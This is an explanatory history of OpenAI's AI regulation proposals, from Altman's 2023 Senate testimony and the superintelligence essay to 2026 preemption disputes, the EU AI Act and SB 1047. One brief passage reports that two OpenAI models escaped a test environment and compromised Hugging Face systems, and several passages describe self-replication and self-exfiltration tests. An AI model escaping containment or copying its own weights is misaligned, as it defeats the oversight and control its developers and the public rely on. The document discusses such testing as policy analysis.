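# OpenAI's policy positions from the 2023 licensing proposals to federal preemption

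## What OpenAI is and what the regulatory dispute is about

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Since May 2023 it has published many proposals on how governments should regulate AI. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws define these models by the computing power used to train them, their cost or their capabilities. In 2023 OpenAI asked for government licences for the most powerful models and for an international inspectorate. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, and in 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that would replace state laws on the same risks.

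The dispute is about how strict the rules should be and, at least as much, about whether Congress, the president, the fifty state legislatures or the companies themselves should write them. A demanding rule can still reduce a company's obligations if it replaces a stricter one, so evaluating a request for regulation requires knowing which level of government would act and what would happen to existing laws.

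### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The strongest systems turned out to need the most computing power, and OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. To raise the money, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit. For example, if the cap were ten times the investment, an investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $10 million, and the nonprofit would keep anything above that.

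*Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), by chief executive Sam Altman, states that the nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary. Directors had a legal duty to the mission, most were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. Much of the capital came from Microsoft, which had invested in 2019 and 2021. In January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a new multi-year, multi-billion-dollar investment from the company. Microsoft also provided supercomputers and was the only outside company to receive the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models. Weights are the learned numbers that let whoever has them run a model. Altman told the senators that Microsoft had no board seat and no control over OpenAI, and that the nonprofit would still govern any AGI.

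OpenAI gave this description to legislators who were deciding whether to regulate it. The description establishes the formal arrangement but gives little indication of how the board would behave under commercial pressure. That arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

ChatGPT was not quite six months old when Altman testified. Most of the world could use it for free, and OpenAI sold a subscription with extra benefits. Developers could also build products on its models, including GPT-4, which had come out that March. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI was both a research organisation controlled by a charity and the seller of a product that had become a household name.

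### Four sources of American AI rules

An act of Congress can bind every developer in the country, and undoing it takes another act. Congress has struggled to pass one on AI, despite many drafts. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported in September 2026 that no federal framework existed. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A House bill in July would have let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would let the federal government block models and would override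 state AI laws.

A president can act faster by issuing an executive order, which needs only a signature. But an order mainly directs federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it the same way. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Donald Trump did this in 2025, when he revoked the previous administration's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI and replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership.

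States have filled much of the gap. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) counts 38 that adopted or enacted AI laws in 2025 alone. Many of these laws do not address catastrophic risks. Colorado requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and Texas requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 (Fortune, 2026), is closer to OpenAI's concerns. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the blog Controlplane Labs, and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. A year before signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

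OpenAI has tried to steer this state activity as well as limit it. In August 2025, it urged California to avoid rules that duplicated or contradicted federal and European ones (OpenAI, 2025). The following summer, its chief global affairs officer used the term "reverse federalism" for a more ambitious plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Under this plan, states pass similar laws that create a national standard in practice, which Congress can then adopt.

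Companies can also make voluntary commitments, which can take effect at once and need no legislature, though a company can usually drop them just as quickly. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported a promise in September 2026 that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress. Two months later, the company's chief scientist called for limits across the industry. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explained that the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

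### Why broad preemption needs Congress

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. The Institute for Law & AI discusses a simple case, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services.

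That act preempts state law expressly, in its text. Preemption can also be implied, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. Sometimes federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety. In other cases, a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. All of these tests depend on Congress's purpose, and the Supreme Court has at times started by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers.

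Without a federal AI statute, state AI laws have very little federal law to conflict with. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to bring about a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but Ropes & Gray conclude that it has no preemptive force of its own because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorised. The president could still have federal lawyers challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set up a task force to do so on 9 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). But the task force has to persuade judges, and companies must keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down.

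The federal government has other ways to challenge state AI laws, but they are narrow. The Federal Communications Commission can override some state rules on telecommunications services, but nobody has shown that AI is a telecommunications service. The federal government can also argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court has recently held that effects beyond a state's borders do not on their own make a law invalid. On 20 March 2026, the White House issued a framework asking Congress for broad preemption of state rules on AI development (lawsnap, *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*).

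Congress had already refused twice to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium from a large budget bill. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) reads this as a clear rejection. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with a few exceptions such as laws of general application. This was much broader than the airline act, as a comparable aviation law would have covered everything about aeroplanes. Ropes & Gray note that Congress then declined to enact a similar moratorium through the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill.

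People who favour preemption usually point to the benefits of uniform rules and to the expertise of federal agencies. Their opponents answer that states can experiment, that state governments are closer to voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. How much either argument weighs depends on the particular proposal, above all on which state laws would go and what federal duty, if any, would replace them. In March 2025 OpenAI offered one version of the exchange. Companies that voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models would receive protection from state rules on frontier model security, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. (The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the government's AI testing body.)

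### Licences, audits and other terms

A licence is permission that a government can refuse or take back. In the United States, for example, a utility needs one to run a nuclear reactor. Under AI licensing, a developer would need one to build or release a model.

Registration requires much less of a developer than licensing does. The developer gives the authorities its name and certain facts, and doesn't have to wait for approval. Registration can also apply to people around the industry. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed AB 1405, a California bill that would create registration requirements for AI auditors. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability, which left open whether developers would need approval.

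In an audit, an independent examiner checks a company's conduct against a standard. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would have large developers hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor might check whether a developer ran the tests that its published safety framework describes. An audit can expose a failure and lead to a penalty, but unlike the refusal of a licence, it does not in itself keep a model off the market.

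The dispute over fair use is separate and concerns copyright law. Fair use allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission, such as quoting a few lines of a novel in a review. Courts consider the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. The doctrine matters to OpenAI because the company trained its models on publicly available content as well as licensed material, and text that anyone can read online may still be under copyright.

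Iterative deployment is OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models gradually, so that it and society learn from real use. For example, the company released its image generator DALL·E 2 as a research preview in early 2022 but did not let developers build it into their own products until November. Altman defended the practice by arguing that no laboratory can foresee every abuse or failure and that institutions need time to adjust. A law requiring approval for every new version would conflict with this practice.

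### How a threat model bears on policy

A threat model describes what could go wrong, how, and at what level of capability. People who are equally afraid of AI can want opposite laws if their threat models differ.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is based on the idea that danger begins only above some level of capability, so rules can start there and leave everyone below alone. Superintelligence is OpenAI's term for future AI dramatically more capable than AGI. OpenAI wanted an international authority to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects well below it would face neither licences nor audits. Such a scheme works only if someone can tell where the threshold lies before a model crosses it. The approach has lasted nonetheless. In November 2026, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported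 that OpenAI was preparing proposals for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems.

Misuse of released products calls for a different safeguard, which is monitoring how people use them. A fraudster or propagandist may need only an ordinary chatbot, far below any such threshold. OpenAI ran its most capable models through its own services, which let it look for abuse with automated detection and human reviewers, and then warn users or act against them. A regulator could require such monitoring, but the requirement would be harder to meet for developers that publish their model weights, because they cannot see how other people use the models on their own computers.

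People who worry most about a rival state see delay as a danger. OpenAI (2025) made a case of this kind to the White House science office in October 2025, using the example of electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States had added 51. Inferring a lead in AI from those figures takes several more steps. Still, someone who fears China would see a six-month wait for a licence as reckless, even if it seems prudent to people who fear superintelligence.

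A model can also cause harm before it is released. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's website, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered those tests.

In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release, and a few pages later called American leadership in computing power "a frontier safety strategy". A company can hold both positions because they address different threats. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint came out a day after a new White House order on AI innovation and security.

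### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

Where a draft or plan became known through the press, the date is that of the report.

| Date | Document or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Altman |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI publishes *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Controlplane Labs |
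| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI proposes preemption in return for voluntary federal review | Insurance Journal |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate strikes the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Hung |
| August 2025 | OpenAI writes to California about harmonising AI rules | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Fortune |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI sends the White House science office its submission on energy | OpenAI |
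| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announces its new corporate structure | OpenAI |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the order on a national AI policy framework | Ropes & Gray |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Controlplane Labs |
| 9 January 2026 | Justice Department creates its AI Litigation Task Force | Washington Legal Foundation |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws | lawsnap |
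| Early June 2026 | White House issues its order on AI innovation and security | Institute for Security and Technology |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI publishes its blueprint for a federal framework | OpenAI |
| 4 June 2026 | House draft proposes three years of preemption | Roll Call |
| 15 July 2026 | Lehane publishes his post on reverse federalism | Lehane |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
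| 23 July 2026 | Two House members unveil the AI Kill Switch Act | Politico |
| August 2026 | OpenAI makes a public request concerning SB 53 | Fortune |
| 9 September 2026 | Lehane calls for mandatory national AI safety rules | Lehane |
| 14 September 2026 | Senate draft would allow Washington to block unsafe models | Stan |
| 15 September 2026 | Altman says OpenAI will slow AI down without waiting for Congress | Constantin |
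| 1 November 2026 | OpenAI reveals plans for "speed limit" proposals | VandeHei and Allen |
| 23 November 2026 | OpenAI's chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development | Deccan Chronicle |

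## The 2023 proposals for a national licence and an international inspectorate

OpenAI made its two best-known requests for regulation within a week in May 2023. On 16 May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that developers of the most powerful AI models should need a government licence. On 22 May, he and two colleagues published an essay calling for an international body to inspect the most advanced projects. Both proposals would have put the heaviest duties on OpenAI and a few rivals and left weaker models largely alone.

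The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of the hearing, shows how receptive the senators were. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Several senators regretted that Congress had done little about social media, and Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods.

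### What Altman wrote and what he said

In his cautious written testimony, Altman argued that companies with the most powerful models should test them internally and externally before release and publish the results. To ensure this, he said, the government "should consider" requiring licences or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives for full compliance. A broad range of experts and organisations would write the safety standards and keep them up to date. He did not propose a new agency or say what should happen to a developer whose model failed a test.

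In his opening statement at the hearing, he told the senators that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements". He no longer mentioned registration, the milder option.

During questioning, Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied, which was stronger than anything in his written text. Graham then suggested an agency that could revoke a licence and so put a company out of business. Altman agreed, saying, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

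Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Republican who asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards for dangerous capabilities, including, for example, a test of whether a model "can self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model self-replicates if it gets new copies of itself running, and self-exfiltrates if it copies its own weights out of its developer's computers. A model would have to pass such tests before deployment. Finally, he proposed that independent experts audit whether the model met the standards, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

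Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, run a preliminary test of this kind to see whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously.

| Subject | Written testimony | Oral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Government should consider licences or registration | A licence for any effort above a certain scale |
| Regulator | None named | A new agency |
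| Enforcement | Incentives for full compliance | The agency could revoke a licence |
| Tests | Internal and external testing before release | Specific tests that a model must pass, such as one for self-replication |
| Outside checks | Experts and organisations would develop ways to validate systems | Compulsory independent audits |
| Other countries | Policymakers should examine intergovernmental oversight | The US should lead, with nuclear inspection as a precedent |

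Most likely, Altman did want a licensing agency in May 2023 and OpenAI's official text committed the company to less. His answer to Kennedy was orderly and specific, he brought up revocation in it himself, and he defended licensing again to at least three other senators. The friendly setting might still have led him to agree to more than OpenAI would put in writing, since Graham included the idea of revocation in his own question and Kennedy had invited the witnesses to imagine themselves "queen or king for a day". OpenAI's later retreat from licensing looks much larger when measured from his spoken answers than from the official text.

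### Which models would need a licence

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a broad technology. She noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. Altman agreed and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for when the technology approached AGI, which he said might take a long time.

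On that account, GPT-4 would have needed no licence. OpenAI was asking for strict regulation of products it did not yet sell, so the request did little to restrict its business in the short run. There is also an innocent explanation for the request, which is that a new agency takes years to set up and staff, so anyone who expects dangerous models later has a good reason to ask for it early.

Jon Ossoff, another Democrat, asked Altman what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest approach would be a threshold of computing power, above which systems would "need to be licensed in a very intense way". Lawmakers would have to adjust the threshold over time, for instance by lowering it as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested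 a model that could help create novel biological agents and a model that could persuade or manipulate people.

The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with Altman's position that licensing was for later systems. Earlier that morning he had told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had cited an early study in which people's views changed after they used an opinionated language model. If the threshold was the ability to influence a person's beliefs, the models of 2023 had arguably crossed it. Altman had asked to send Ossoff a considered list instead of improvising, so it would be unfair to treat the example as a legislative draft, but it shows how hard it is to define a capability threshold that a developer could apply.

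Montgomery of IBM would have avoided the problem by regulating uses, with strict rules for AI in elections, for example, and light ones or none for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator cannot sort general-purpose models by use. Her objection is strongest for the capabilities that Altman wanted to test, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, because the danger exists before any customer has chosen a use for the model. IBM's approach makes more sense for a hiring tool that discriminates, because the harm depends on where an employer applies it.

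Altman wanted startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold to work under "a different framework". He told Peter Welch, a Democrat, that they would still have to comply with some rules, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

### The superintelligence essay

Six days after the hearing, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because such systems might threaten humanity's survival, they argued that governments could not wait for accidents before responding.

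They wanted the leading developers to coordinate and proposed two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to "a certain rate per year", with a new international organisation backing the agreement.

OpenAI gave no figure for the cap and did not say how to measure capability, which has no agreed unit. The parties might, for example, choose a set of tests on which the best model scores 40 per cent and allow a rise of ten points a year. A developer would learn its new model's score only after paying for most of the training. If the model reached 60 per cent, the developer would have to shelve or weaken it, and its staff would still know how to build it. The parties could instead limit computing power, which they can count in advance, but better algorithms would keep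 raising capability within that limit. A yearly cap would also have to bind every leading developer, because any developer outside the agreement would gain on the others each year.

The inspectorate was the more developed idea. The three authors expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The AI agency could inspect and audit projects above the threshold, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a model and set its level of security. The authors hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

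"Governance of superintelligence" also proposed that the new body concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Projects below the capability threshold would be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to weaker models would draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

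The exemption depended on the model, not the size of the company. A startup that trained a model above the threshold would have faced the full regime, while OpenAI's weaker models would have been exempt. Altman had spoken in the Senate of both weaker models and smaller companies, and people often confuse the two when describing OpenAI's proposal.

The essay defended OpenAI's decision to build the technology by arguing that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, because the cost of building it was falling each year and the number of developers was growing quickly. The same trends could make the inspectorate's work harder. Inspection is easier than prohibition as long as only a few enormous projects can reach the threshold, but if costs keep falling, inspectors will have to watch more and smaller projects. The essay did not say how the inspectorate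 would work once a dangerous project no longer needed an unusual amount of computing power.

### How the regime would work, step by step

Neither the testimony nor the essay sets out a full procedure, but together they contain most of the parts. Imagine a developer that plans to run 30,000 specialised chips for 100 days, with each chip performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would take roughly 10²⁶ operations:

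30,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

The main advantage of a computing-power threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, is that a developer knows before it starts training whether it needs permission. A threshold based on whether the model could help to make a biological weapon could not be applied at this stage, because there would be no model to test.

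The regulator could check the developer's claims against chip sales and electricity use. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so their sales records would show who had bought 30,000 of them. That many chips would also draw at least 30 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide from a power company.

The next step is a review before training. When Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause, Altman rejected a "calendar-clock pause" and said that what mattered were safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Since a model can't be tested before it is trained, an agency at this stage could examine the developer's security, its plans for stopping a run that went wrong, and how its previous models had behaved.

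After training, the developer and outside experts would test the model for dangerous capabilities. To test for self-exfiltration, they might put it in a sealed environment with the tools a hostile operator could give it, and see whether it could find its weights and move them to another machine. A success would prove that the model has the capability, but a failure might only mean that the prompt or tools weren't good enough, so auditors would need enough access to try better ones.

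The agency could then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of users. Marcus suggested a similar approach when he distinguished a release to a million people from one to a hundred million. He preferred the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and would have required the developer to show that benefits outweighed harms before widespread release.

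After approval, the agency would keep monitoring the model and could withdraw the licence. Revocation works well when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, but it has little effect once the developer has published the weights, because thousands of people may have copies. A careful agency would therefore hesitate to approve open publication of any model above the threshold. Altman's assurances to the open-source community covered less capable models and did not address this case.

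The international inspectorate would sit above the national agencies. Without it, a developer that could not get a licence in one country might train its models in another.

These proposals depend on a regulator that understands the technology. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned the witnesses that even if Congress created ten new agencies, "you guys will run circles around them" unless it gave the agencies money and scientific expertise.

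### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Altman relied on nuclear precedents for both proposals. When Welch compared an AI licence with the licence for a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy". When Durbin asked how an international authority could bind everyone, Altman answered, "We've done it before with the IAEA." He admitted the idea sounded naive, but thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to adopt, because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive chips and American power over the companies concerned.

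The comparison is partly apt because training a leading model and enriching uranium both require large, expensive facilities and equipment from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors can find such facilities, and governments can control exports of the equipment.

But nuclear inspectors can measure a physical substance. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and its inspectors check a state's accounts against the material on site. They can do this because physics fixes the amount needed for a bomb within fairly narrow limits. No comparable number exists for AI. The computing power needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so a threshold that covers dangerous models this year may not cover them in two years. If better methods halved the computing power needed for the training run described above, the same model would take about 5 × 10²⁵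 operations and would not need a licence.

Plutonium is also hard to copy. Stealing some reduces the owner's stock, and making more requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, however, can copy them at almost no cost and run them on far fewer chips than training required. An inspectorate that watched only the large training centres would miss most of what happened to models after training.

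Durbin raised another difference. The American government was involved in nuclear technology from the first day, whereas private companies developed the leading AI models and were already selling them to the public when Congress held its hearing. Chips are also harder to single out, because the same chips can train both dangerous and harmless models, and counting them does not reveal what a company is doing with them.

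The IAEA has weaker powers than OpenAI wanted for an AI equivalent. It does not license power reactors, which is the job of national regulators, and it cannot shut one down. It can report a state that breaks its safeguards agreement to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on other members. An AI inspectorate on the same terms might exempt the United States and China, the two countries where inspection would matter most.

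Nuclear inspection has also failed. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. A state could try to hide a data centre in the same way. Graham raised a related political problem when he told Altman that a world organisation would never get the problem right without doing something about China. Altman answered that it did not have to be a world organisation, provided that some set of controls had global effect, but he did not explain how those controls would cover China.

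### *Frontier AI Regulation*

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) set out the fullest version of the licensing idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023. They came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, and included Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. Leung and Brundage had earlier been thanked in the superintelligence essay for their help.

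The paper specified much of what Altman had left vague. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone design a biological or chemical weapon. The rules would therefore cover a developer whose model might be dangerous, even if nobody had shown that it was. The paper mentioned training runs above 10²⁶ operations as one simple way to identify such models.

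Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would not be enough. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, either during training or after release, when users find new techniques. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it. Capabilities also spread quickly, because others can steal, copy or reproduce a model. This third reason is the main argument for regulating development as well as release, because someone may steal a model's weights before a regulator examines the finished model.

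The paper proposed a regime with three parts. Experts and government would set safety standards, developers would register and report so that officials knew what was being developed, and some mechanism would enforce the standards. For enforcement, the paper considered both a supervisory authority with power to punish violations and a licensing system for deployment or development. The proposed standards included thorough risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the risk assessments, and monitoring after release.

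Requiring registration before licences makes sense. A licence's value depends on the standard a developer has to meet to get one, and in 2023 there were few reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. An agency that issued licences at once would have had to rely on the developers' own judgment or refuse nearly every application. Registration would have let officials learn while experts worked on the tests.

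The paper is weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted. It treated licensing as one of several options and stated that individual authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. It shows that OpenAI's policy staff were working seriously on licensing two months after the hearing, but the company never adopted the paper as a draft law.

### The objection about regulatory capture

At the hearing, Welch asked the witnesses about the dangers of a new agency. Marcus said an obvious one was regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. He said the government might appear to act while nothing really happened, and "we just keep out the little players" because only large companies could handle the regulatory burden. Blumenthal later made a similar point about rules that help the biggest companies get bigger.

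Hawley's version was broader. He said that federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he thought this had been so for a hundred years. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Digital Watch's transcript of the hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2023), records that Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI, though he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on misinformation produced in bulk. Lawsuits also compensate people after the damage, so they are little use against the catastrophes Altman wanted licences to prevent.

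Altman had addressed the point about small companies before Marcus raised it, telling Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. The superintelligence essay later took the same position, with an exemption for models below the threshold.

This is a good reply for most small developers, since a university laboratory or a startup that built an app on someone else's model would never have come near the threshold. It works less well for a company growing towards the frontier, the kind most likely to become a serious competitor. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million for each licence, they would add 2 per cent to a training budget of $1 billion and 20 per cent to one of $100 million. Delay would also hurt the growing company more, because an established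 company can keep selling its existing model while it waits.

The threshold does even less to address Hawley's worry about the people who would run the agency. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone else was qualified, he offered to send recommendations. The exchange was light-hearted, but it points to a difficulty, because in 2023 many of the people who understood frontier models worked for the companies that built them.

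Cory Booker, a Democrat, worried about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman expected only a small number of companies to build the leading models because of the resources required. He saw dangers in this but also benefits, including that the government would have fewer companies to keep "a careful eye on". He also called for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors, according to Digital Watch. The argument is reasonable on safety grounds, but Altman ran one of these companies, and the argument also makes a market with few competitors sound desirable.

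None of this proves that OpenAI asked for licences to hold back rivals. Marcus warned of capture but still wanted an agency with the power to recall products. He was sitting beside Altman, and told the senators that Altman was obviously sincere about his fears. IBM, which had far more experience of dealing with regulators, told Graham that no new agency was needed. A company could have made the May 2023 proposals because it feared superintelligence or because it wanted to protect its lead, so the proposals alone do not establish OpenAI's motive.

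### The July 2023 commitments and what came after

The government first responded on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July, he commended the administration for recognising the need to act, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year.

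The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated content. Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already on the market, so current products were again excluded.

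Much of this resembled the requirements in Altman's written testimony. It was also the first stage described in the superintelligence essay, in which companies voluntarily adopt parts of the regime. The commitments did not include the agency, the revocable licence or the test that could keep a model off the market, all of which Altman had proposed in his oral answers. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

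In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. This was a lower threshold than the one Altman had described to Hirono. The law would also have let people sue over harm from AI, as Hawley had suggested in May. Congress did not enact the proposal.

In October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. The order told developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same threshold as an example three months earlier. The order required only reports, and developers did not have to wait for a response before releasing a model.

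Congress has still not passed a licensing law, and governments have not created an inspectorate with the powers that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described. OpenAI meanwhile lobbied over the European Union's AI Act. In 2026 it asked Congress for compulsory evaluation of the most capable models, but no longer asked for a licence.

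## OpenAI's response to the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the European Union was already drafting a binding law, the AI Act. In August 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. OpenAI lobbied to narrow the European law and opposed the California bill outright.

### The 2022 white paper on the AI Act

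The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems mainly by use. A system for screening job applicants, for instance, would be "high-risk", and its provider would have to keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling at the time, did not fit this scheme because a customer could use it to summarise a novel or rank job applicants. By 2022 European legislators were discussing whether general-purpose systems should themselves count as high-risk.

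*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on European Commission records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and expressed concern that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not explain what good regulation would look like. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with specific amendments.

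Its main complaint concerned an exemption in the draft that let a provider avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this gave companies a reason not to study how people might misuse their models, since those that did would lose the exemption. It wanted to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it. The criticism was sound, but the remedy was lenient because OpenAI's wording did not provide for anyone outside the company to check the assessments.

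In the white paper, OpenAI also objected to a European Parliament amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for human writing, as GPT-3 could. OpenAI preferred to rely on a separate article that required companies to tell people when content came from an AI.

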